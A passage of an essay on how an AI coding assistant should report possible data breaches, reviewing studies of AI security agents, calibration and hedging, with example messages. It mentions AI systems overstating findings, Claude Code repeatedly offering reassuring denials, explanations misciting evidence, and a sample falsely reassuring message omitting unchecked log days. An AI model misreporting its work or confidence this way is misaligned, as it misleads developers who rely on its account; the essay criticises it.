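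On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system, and the difference in their overall scores could be due to chance. Much of the gain probably comes from how that agent gathers evidence rather than from the debate between agents, so a coding assistant that works alone may also benefit.

### When the tools disagree

An assistant often relies on other programs' verdicts as well as on raw logs. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) gave language models the verdicts of four programs that classify network traffic, and made some of them report the same wrong answer, either labelling an attack "benign" or labelling harmless traffic an attack.

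When one of the four programs was wrong, the two main models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to between 50 and 72 per cent. They seldom believed the wrong program, but mostly referred the case to a human, even when the other three agreed. When three programs were wrong, accuracy was 13 per cent or less, and the models adopted the false answer in about half the cases. Their explanations show that they were largely counting how many programs gave each answer.

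The models also had trouble when the programs disagreed without any tampering. On 300 such samples, one model declined to decide in 63 per cent of cases. A fixed formula that weighted each program by its past reliability was right at least 99 per cent of the time.

These models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may weigh evidence better. But any model could easily make this mistake. If three security dashboards all read the shop's bucket log, an assistant that reports "three tools confirm the theft" is counting one piece of evidence three times.

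To correct for this, Zhang compared the traffic itself with known examples, which the faulty programs could not alter. With three programs wrong, this raised accuracy to between 84 and 88 per cent. However, the comparison alone was perfectly accurate on this dataset, so the language model added nothing to it. When Zhang put errors into the comparison, the system tended to repeat them. An assistant should therefore open the underlying log when tools conflict and check that the log is complete.

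### Whether one system makes both mistakes

These tests suggest that one model can be both alarmist and complacent, though they differ in what they can show. If so, a developer can't correct for her model's errors by assuming they always go in the same direction.

| Test | Innocent cases | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes | None, since every incident has an attacker | Counted as wrong actions | Visible as inaction, but not penalised |
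| Wang and colleagues | None | Not measurable | Measured |
| Tsegai and colleagues | 1,022 of 1,247 alerts | Measured | Measured |
| Zhang | One of six kinds of traffic | Combined with other errors | Combined with other errors |

Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek 3.2 appear in both of the first two tests. Sonnet 4.5 acted against innocent targets in 18 of Barnes's 40 incidents and earned only 56 per cent of the marks for finding persistence on the compromised servers. DeepSeek 3.2 acted against innocent targets in 26 incidents and earned 47 per cent. The tasks differ so much that these results are only suggestive.

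The alert test gives better evidence, because the model and the alerts stayed the same. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that, after criticising its own decisions, it missed about 115 attack alerts and raised 65 false alarms in a single run. The instructions also affected which kind of error it made. Self-criticism mainly turned dismissals into alarms and raised false alarms from 8 to 65, while the checking questions mainly turned alarms into dismissals and cut the attacks caught from 121 to 67. Telling an assistant to be more careful may therefore only replace one kind of error with the other, unless the assistant also gathers more evidence.

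The claim is weaker for theft. Of the 225 attack alerts, 223 came from scanning, in which an attacker looks for a way in, so a system that misses an alert has not necessarily missed a theft. The compromised servers included stolen data, but only a few of the 280 marking points concern it.

None of the error rates apply to everyday development either, because attacks are much rarer there. With self-criticism, GPT-4.1 caught about 49 per cent of attacks and raised an alarm on about 6 per cent of innocent alerts. In the test, 63 per cent of its alarms were real. If only one alert in a thousand were an attack, fewer than one in a hundred of the same system's alarms would be real.

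### Letting the system answer "uncertain"

Most of these tests reward reaching a decision, but a first report often has to leave a question open. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), the system can call an alert malicious, benign or uncertain, or request further investigation. "Uncertain" means that the evidence is inconclusive and offers no promising lead, while a request for investigation means that a decision requires more data. This resembles the difference between a record that no longer exists and one that nobody has read yet.

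The models were significantly more accurate with the structured workflow than without it. But the data came from two half-hour periods of one server's logs, one during an attack and one outside it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often "uncertain" is the right answer elsewhere.

An assistant that can say "uncertain" can say it too often, as Zhang's models did when honest tools gave conflicting results. In case C, the log shows a full download by an outsider, so calling the theft uncertain would be a mistake.

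### Stated confidence

Researchers call a model's statement of its certainty, in words or numbers, verbalised confidence. They can test its calibration by collecting many findings that the model rated at, say, 70 per cent and counting how many were true. If about 70 in 100 were true, the model is well calibrated at that level.

A firm could test the assistant's calibration on old incidents whose outcome it knows, but it would need a lot of them. If the assistant rated 20 findings at 70 per cent, it would usually get between 10 and 18 right even if it were perfectly calibrated.

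The security tests provide very little evidence about how well models state their certainty. Wang and colleagues include "honesty and confidence calibration" among the skills they grade, but only seven of their 280 marking points cover it. Five of those seven also cover whether the model found the attacker's way in, so a model may earn a good mark more for finding it than for stating its certainty honestly.

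AIDA's agents state their confidence as a number, which can be far off. In one published case, the investigating agent saw seven successful logins to one email account from one internal address within three minutes, and called this an attack with a confidence of 0.95. The second agent objected that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same trace, and the third correctly dismissed the alert. The first agent gave a precise number even though nothing in the logs pointed specifically to an attack. We can't tell from one case how often this happens.

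Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude had frequently overstated its findings during intrusions for which attackers misused it.

### Training models to hedge faithfully

One way to improve a model's stated certainty is to match it to how consistently the model answers. If a model gives a different answer each time someone repeats a question, it shouldn't sound sure of any of them. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained three models to follow this principle.

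They measured a model's confidence in a statement by sampling further answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict it. They then compared this with how certain the statement sounds to a reader. For a single statement, the score is

faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

where C is the confidence from repeated sampling and D is the certainty that the wording conveys, both between 0 and 1.

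Suppose an assistant answers the question in case B ten times, and six times it answers that the visitor was a stranger. Its confidence in that answer is 0.6. "A stranger downloaded the records" sounds completely certain, so D is 1 and the score is 0.6. If readers take "probably" to mean about 65 per cent, D for "A stranger probably downloaded the records" is about 0.65 and the score is about 0.95.

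Eikema and colleagues averaged the scores for a whole test across levels of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. The untrained models scored 0.52 or 0.53, so their wording conveyed almost nothing about their consistency. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59, so such an instruction helped very little, at least with these models, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters.

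To train the models, the researchers collected ten answers to each of several thousand trivia questions, worked out the confidence for each answer and had another model insert a phrase expressing it. Answers with a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 got "likely", and those above 0.90 got "certain". After training, the models scored between 0.71 and 0.79. The largest model did nearly as well on two other sets of questions, and its answers were only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points less accurate than before.

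An answer can faithfully express a model's confidence and still be wrong. Repeated sampling reveals doubt only when the model's errors vary. If an assistant blames a runaway program for a crash in all ten samples, its confidence is 1, and "this is certainly a runaway program" gets a perfect score even if malware caused the crash. In the LiteLLM transcript, Claude Code returned to that kind of explanation several times, so training for faithfulness might not have softened its denials at all.

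The method also needs adapting for an investigation, because the answer in case B depends on which logs the assistant opens, while trivia answers come from what a model has learned. If the assistant samples ten conclusions from one set of log entries, all ten rest on the same incomplete evidence. If it investigated ten times from scratch, it might open different logs each time, which would be more informative but slower and more expensive. Repetition alone is unlikely to be enough, since in the alert test a majority vote over three investigations caught fewer attacks than a single simple one.

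If an assistant gives different answers when asked repeatedly whether a breach occurred, it should not claim to be sure. It has to show the record that supports its answers even when they all agree.

### How much readers trust the answer

Readers may take an answer as more certain than it was stated to be. Steyvers and colleagues found in a 2025 study that people overestimate how accurate language models' answers are. Longer explanations increased people's trust even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better.

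An assistant that investigates a possible theft tends to produce a lot of text, with timelines, file names and decoded commands. This detail may look like proof to a developer who can't check it quickly. Two pages on how a thief could have used an open storage bucket may well be more convincing than one sentence on the same point, even though they are no more evidence of theft.

The explanation can also misdescribe the evidence. In an early version of his system, Zhang found 307 cases in which a model adopted a false answer even though the independent comparison pointed to the true one. In 88 per cent of them, the model's explanation cited that comparison as support for the false answer. Someone who read only the explanation would have thought that the model had confirmed its answer against independent evidence. A fixed rule applied to the same numbers avoided the mistake.

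Quoting the log entry itself takes one line, and a developer can compare the quote with the original. This answers one argument for longer explanations, that she can't correct an inference she never sees. A paragraph about what the entry means takes longer to read and contains less that she can check.

### What the developers ask of their models

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, asks the model to base its certainty on evidence and sound reasoning, and not to convey more or less confidence than it has. It also expects Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do in a task, how confident it is in its conclusions and what mistakes it made.

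Eikema and colleagues measure something close to whether a model follows the rule against conveying more confidence than Claude has. Claude could follow that rule and still be sincerely mistaken, so requiring evidence matters more in an investigation. It is just as important that the assistant be honest about what it didn't do, because when a reassuring answer is wrong, the main reason is often that a log wasn't searched.

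The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec roughly ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, an assistant that hedges everything makes its right answers worse. If the log records that an unknown address downloaded the file, for example, "an unknown address downloaded the file" is a better answer than "someone may have downloaded the file".

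The ranking works less well when a finding contains several claims. In case A, the assistant can be confident that the bucket was open but should give no answer about the 61 days without logs. The ranking also treats all confident wrong answers alike, although false reassurance and false alarms do different kinds of harm.

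## Wording the finding for a developer

Once the assistant has sorted its findings and estimated the likelihoods, it has to fit them into a message that a developer can read in the middle of other work. If every such message follows the same order, she learns where to look:

1. the most serious confirmed fact
2. anything the assistant suspects, with the likelihood and the reason
3. anything it doesn't know, with the check that would settle it
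4. what to do now
5. what can wait

This order rests on reasoning about how an interrupted person reads, not on an experiment comparing it with others.

The confirmed fact goes first because a busy developer may read only one sentence, and later checks are least likely to overturn a confirmed fact. It should be the most serious fact that the evidence supports. If the assistant opened with "your storage bucket is public" in case C, the developer might close the bucket and go back to work without learning that an outsider has the customer file.

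The assistant should give the reason before the instruction, even though making the files private is urgent in all three cases. A developer who sees the instruction first has to read on for the reason before she can decide whether to follow it. But if an intruder is copying data at that moment, "Block this address now" should come first.

When the assistant suspects a breach, it should say why. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), an exploratory study, found that developers often hesitated to trust an AI's suggestion without outside validation and wanted supporting evidence. If the assistant writes "the visitor listed the bucket first", the developer can compare that with what she knows of her colleagues' habits.

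The assistant should state how likely the event is, rather than how confident it is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Eight interviews can't show how common these readings are, but a developer could easily misread "Breach confidence: 70%" in the same way. "A 70% chance that the address belongs to a stranger" is much harder to misread.

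Each unknown comes with a check so that the developer can act on it. In *Rasoi* (2026), a study of a tool that displays a coding agent's changes visually, 10 of 12 participants said the tool made them more confident in their own understanding of the system, but only two said it increased their trust in the agent. A breach message should likewise aim to build the developer's confidence in her own understanding more than her trust in the agent, because she has to answer for her decisions.

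### The message for case A

> Anyone on the internet can read 48,000 customers' records in your storage bucket, and has been able to for the past 91 days. A file beside them contains a password that still opens your main database. I don't know whether anyone has copied the data. The bucket's logs show no downloads from unknown addresses in the last 30 days, but they don't cover the 61 days before that. I haven't yet read the database logs, which may show whether anyone used the password. I recommend making both files private and replacing the password now. The bucket's logs also need copying now, because a day's worth expires every night. Whoever handles legal matters should see this today, since exposed customer data can carry a reporting deadline. Deciding whether to close the shop can wait until I've read the database logs.

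The message contains no likelihood, but the developer can follow every instruction without one.

"The bucket's logs go back no further" is safer than "no older logs exist", because somebody may have kept a copy elsewhere. If the shop's web pages load their photos from the bucket, "make both files private" is safer than "close the bucket", because closing it would leave the shop without pictures and someone might hurriedly undo the change.

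### Two bad versions of the same message

An alarmist version of case A might read like this, with the faulty words in bold:

> You've been hacked. Your storage bucket has been open to the public for three months, your users' data has leaked, and attackers have your database password. I recommend closing the shop immediately.

A falsely reassuring version might read:

> Your storage bucket was public for a while, but the good news is that I checked the logs and there's **no sign of a problem**. I've made it private, so **you're safe**. You might want to change the database password **at some point**.

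| Words | What the developer will understand | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "hacked" | Somebody broke in | Nobody needed to break in, and no record shows a stranger |
| "your users' data is out" | Thieves have the records | Anyone could read the records, and nobody knows whether anyone copied them |
| "Attackers have your database password" | A criminal has opened the configuration file | Anyone could have opened it |
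| "no sign of a problem" | A full search found nothing wrong | 48,000 records were public, and the search covered 30 of 91 days |
| "you're safe" | Nobody has the data or can get more of it | Anyone who copied the password could still use it |
| "at some point" | The password isn't urgent | Replacing it is worthwhile even if the chance of theft is 1 in 200 |

An assistant can easily make the mistake of writing "Your users' data is out", because some engineers would use those words for a file that is merely public. "Anyone could read your users' data" is about as short and has only one meaning. Telling the developer to close the shop is also wrong, because closing makes sense only if the chance of theft is above about 80 per cent.

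The reassuring version is harder to recognize as misleading because much of it is true. The bucket was public, and the assistant checked the logs and made the bucket private. The assistant only left out how few days the logs cover.

### The messages for cases B and C

In case B the assistant has a suspicion to report:

> On 3 June an untraced address listed your public storage bucket and received part of the customer export, enough for about 310 of its 48,000 customers. I think it's likely (a 60 to 75 per cent chance, by my estimate) that the visitor had no right to the data, because a scanner has to list a bucket to see what's in it. It could also be an employee or contractor working from home, and comparing the address with their connections should settle it. The bucket's logs don't cover the first 61 days, and I haven't read the database logs yet. I recommend tracing the address now, making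 the bucket's files private, replacing the database password stored beside the export and copying the logs. I also recommend showing this to whoever handles legal matters today, since there may be a reporting deadline. Closing the shop can wait unless the database logs show access by a stranger.

In case C there is nothing left to estimate about the download:

> An unknown address downloaded your whole customer export, with 48,000 customers' records, on 9 June at 03:40. The bucket's log shows all 310 MB going out, and the address matches no employee, contractor or backup job. I don't know whether anyone has misused the data. Signs of misuse would include a ransom note or customers reporting emails that quote their real orders. I haven't read the database logs yet, which may show whether whoever downloaded the export also used the password stored beside it. I suggest calling whoever handles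 security and legal matters now, making the bucket's files private, replacing the password and copying the logs. You can then decide whether to close the shop, which makes sense only if an intruder could still do more damage than a day's lost sales. Finding out how the bucket became public can wait.

The message has no exclamation marks or words in capitals, and doesn't need them, because the fact is alarming enough.

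### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

All three messages say that something is unknown, and people who publish figures have long worried that admitting this makes readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website.

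In one experiment, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group saw a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The study's term for this sentence is "verbal" uncertainty, but unlike a word such as "likely", it gives no idea of how large the doubt is.

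Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and the sentence lowered it by 0.55, a moderate one. The range had no measurable effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the sentence lowered that trust by 0.21. Adding only "estimated" or "around" didn't make readers notice any uncertainty. Among 1,531 readers on the BBC website, a range around the unemployment rate made the figure seem slightly less certain but didn't reduce trust in it.

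*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern for COVID-19 figures among 10,519 people in 12 countries, though the vague sentence reduced trust less. The paper advises giving a quantity wherever possible. Neither that study nor a second one in the UK found that admitting uncertainty raised trust. An assistant therefore can't count on gaining a developer's trust by admitting the gap in the logs, but it should still admit it because she needs to know.

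By this evidence, "there is some uncertainty about whether anyone accessed the data" is a poor sentence for case A, and "that leaves 61 days unchecked" is a better one. The evidence applies only loosely, though, because the ranges concerned the size of a number, such as the 310 customers in case B, and not whether an event had happened. Lower trust also isn't always a loss, since a developer who relies less on the empty search after learning about the missing 61 days has understood the message.

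Readers may also fail to notice how large a gap is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people showed no clear change in how uncertain they thought the number was. So the message for case A adds that 61 days is two thirds of the exposure.

### Hedges in AI answers

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on hedges in AI answers. In it, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. Its answers were based on Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, so they come from a much older generation of models. For one group, half the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but it seems".

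| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

The first-person hedges improved people's accuracy, but only back to roughly the level of those who had no AI. They also made people less willing to use the system. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which could be due to chance.

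Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. A coding assistant that hedges only where its evidence is weak might do better, but this experiment didn't test that.

The wording of the hedge also affected how people explained the uncertainty. About 21 per cent of those who saw "I'm not sure" blamed the limits of the system, compared with 7 per cent of those who saw the impersonal version, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. An assistant can therefore word its hedge to show whether the gap is in its own work or in the records. It can say "I haven't read the database logs" when it could still read them, and "The bucket's logs go back no further" when more work on the same logs won't help.

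In a newer and much larger experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a single chatbot answer about house plants, physics or medicine. Some answers had a confidence mark, some had source icons and some had neither. On average, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference was tiny, even though some of these people saw confidence marks of "85%" or "30%". A bare confidence score at the end of a breach message would probably do little to change how accurate a developer thinks the message is.

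Participants also trusted percentages slightly less at first than simple "high" and "low" labels. This is consistent with the advice to give a quantity, because van der Bles and colleagues compared numbers with a vague sentence, not with labels. Many of the answers in the experiment with labels were wrong, so trust was often misplaced.

A more serious doubt is whether the numbers are reliable. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on situations designed to be uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 per cent of them when it answered in words, but in 80 per cent when it had to choose a number on a scale. If a coding assistant behaves like that, the "60 to 75 per cent" in case B could be less reliable than the "likely" beside it. The problem may be smaller here, because the experiment used a simple rating scale, not a range argued from log entries.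 But requiring a reason only partly protects against it, because a model can give a plausible reason for a bad number. If the assistant can't say what would raise or lower its estimate, it should leave the number out and give only the evidence.

Presenting the uncertainty in more detail can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on single words or word fragments made people agree with an AI more often, apparently without helping them spot its errors. A more structured display led people to click fewer links and make fewer web searches. A tidy list of unknowns could likewise lead a developer to check less, because she might feel that the assistant has already done the checking. The message for case B therefore puts tracing the address among the things to do now, which should help, though she may still skip it.

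### A follow-up and a correction

Suppose that, two days after the message for case A, somebody finds a copy of the older logs, and they show a full download. The assistant should put the new fact first, then say what it claimed before, what changed and which actions still stand:

> An unknown address downloaded your whole customer export on 2 April. On 10 June I told you that I didn't know whether anyone had copied the data. Since then, a copy of the older access logs has turned up in a backup. It shows all 310 MB going to an address that matches no employee, contractor or backup job. I still recommend keeping both files private and keeping the new password. I now also recommend calling whoever handles legal matters immediately. I need to search the database logs from 2 April until you replaced the password, because the visitor could have used the old one in that time. I still don't know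 whether anyone has misused the data.

The assistant has nothing to retract, because it had listed the theft as unknown and said which days it couldn't check. If it had written "you're safe", the developer would now have good reason to doubt everything else it told her. Writing "hacked" would also have been unjustified, though she might now think it was right. Based on the evidence at the time, the chance of theft was around 22 per cent, so the same message would have been false for nearly four in five shops with the same evidence.

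In case B, suppose the untraced address turns out to belong to a contractor:

> The visitor I reported at 14:10 was your contractor. I had estimated a 60 to 75 per cent chance that it was someone with no right to the data. I've since learned that the address belongs to his office, he has confirmed that he opened the export on 3 June, and you've told me he's allowed to use it. I now have no sign of a stranger in the last 30 days, but I still can't check the 61 days before that. I still recommend keeping the bucket's files private and finishing replacing the password, because anyone could have read it for 91 days, whoever made this visit. Could you please send this correction to everyone who received the first message?

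The assistant has to ask whose address it is and whether that person was allowed to open the file. If the shop had hired the contractor only to fix its photo gallery, he would have had no right to the customer records, and his visit would be unauthorised access even though his identity is known.

The assistant doesn't need to apologise for its estimate, which left a 25 to 40 per cent chance of an innocent explanation. About one in three such estimates should need a correction like this. If most of them do, the assistant is overestimating the chance of a breach.

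The paragraph on what still applies is the most important part of this correction, because a developer who reads "it was only the contractor" may well make the files public again or drop the password change. Her shop is now in the same position as in case A, where making the files private and changing the password were already worthwhile.

### The demand for a yes or no

A developer who asks "Have we been breached?" has a decision to make, and an answer full of percentages can feel like a refusal. She is right to want a definite answer, and people do act on them. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), bilingual participants relied on confidently worded answers to trivia questions between 55 and 79 per cent of the time, depending on the language. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews evidence that training on human ratings pushes models towards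 confident answers, probably because these seem more helpful to the raters.

A wrong answer does more damage if it was stated confidently. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said he would be very angry about a wrong answer marked as high confidence, and would probably stop using AI. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles similarly says that journalists who report estimates as absolutes may cause resentment if people end up feeling misled.

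The message form gives a yes or no to every question that has one. In case A, strangers could read the records, the developer should replace the password today, and she shouldn't close the shop yet. It can't tell her whether anyone copied the data, and no choice of words can fix that. If she insists, the assistant can at least be brief:

> I can't say yes or no, because two thirds of the period has no logs. Replace the password either way.

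### Hedging that protects the assistant

Another objection is that graded wording soon becomes boilerplate that the assistant adds to every answer to avoid blame. One of Kim and colleagues' participants thought the system expressed uncertainty so that it wouldn't be responsible if it was wrong.

The objection is correct about stock phrases. "I can't rule out unauthorised access" would be true of almost any shop on the internet, so this developer learns nothing from it. "The bucket's logs go back no further than 30 days" is a fact about her shop that she can check. An assistant can test each hedge by asking whether it would fit equally well in a message about a different system. If it would, the assistant should replace it with the fact behind it or delete it.

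The five-part form could become boilerplate as well. The assistant should leave out any empty part, as the message for case C leaves out the likelihood. It should also use the form only for findings about personal data, passwords and keys. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) warns of developers who trust security-sensitive code as much as routine code, and recommends flagging assumptions where misplaced trust would do the most harm. If the assistant used the same form for every untidy function, a message about customer records would no longer stand out.

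The line about legal matters is still a weakness because it is nearly the same in every message, and a developer who sees it often will stop reading it. The assistant can drop the line once she confirms that the right person knows. Until then it should keep the line, because a missed deadline would be worse than the repetition.

### Calm wording as permission to delay

A developer may take a calm message to mean that the problem can wait. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* gives this worry some support, noting that people may find chatbots' cooperative, non-confrontational tone trustworthy and become less critical. Clear warnings can also go unheeded, as Demir and colleagues found when they reported exposed keys.

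The assistant conveys urgency by stating times and consequences. "Copy the logs, because a day's worth expires every night" gives the developer a reason to act this evening, which "URGENT" does not, and lets her judge whether the reason is good.

This won't always be enough. Someone finishing a release at six in the evening may read "make both files private", agree, and still leave it until morning. A message that says "hacked" might get her to act at once, which would be better in this one case. But for most shops in case A's position, "hacked" would be a false alarm.

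The assistant should make it easier for the developer to act. If it has permission to change the storage settings, it can end its message with "Shall I make both files private now?", so she only has to type "yes". If she doesn't answer, it should ask again before the session ends.
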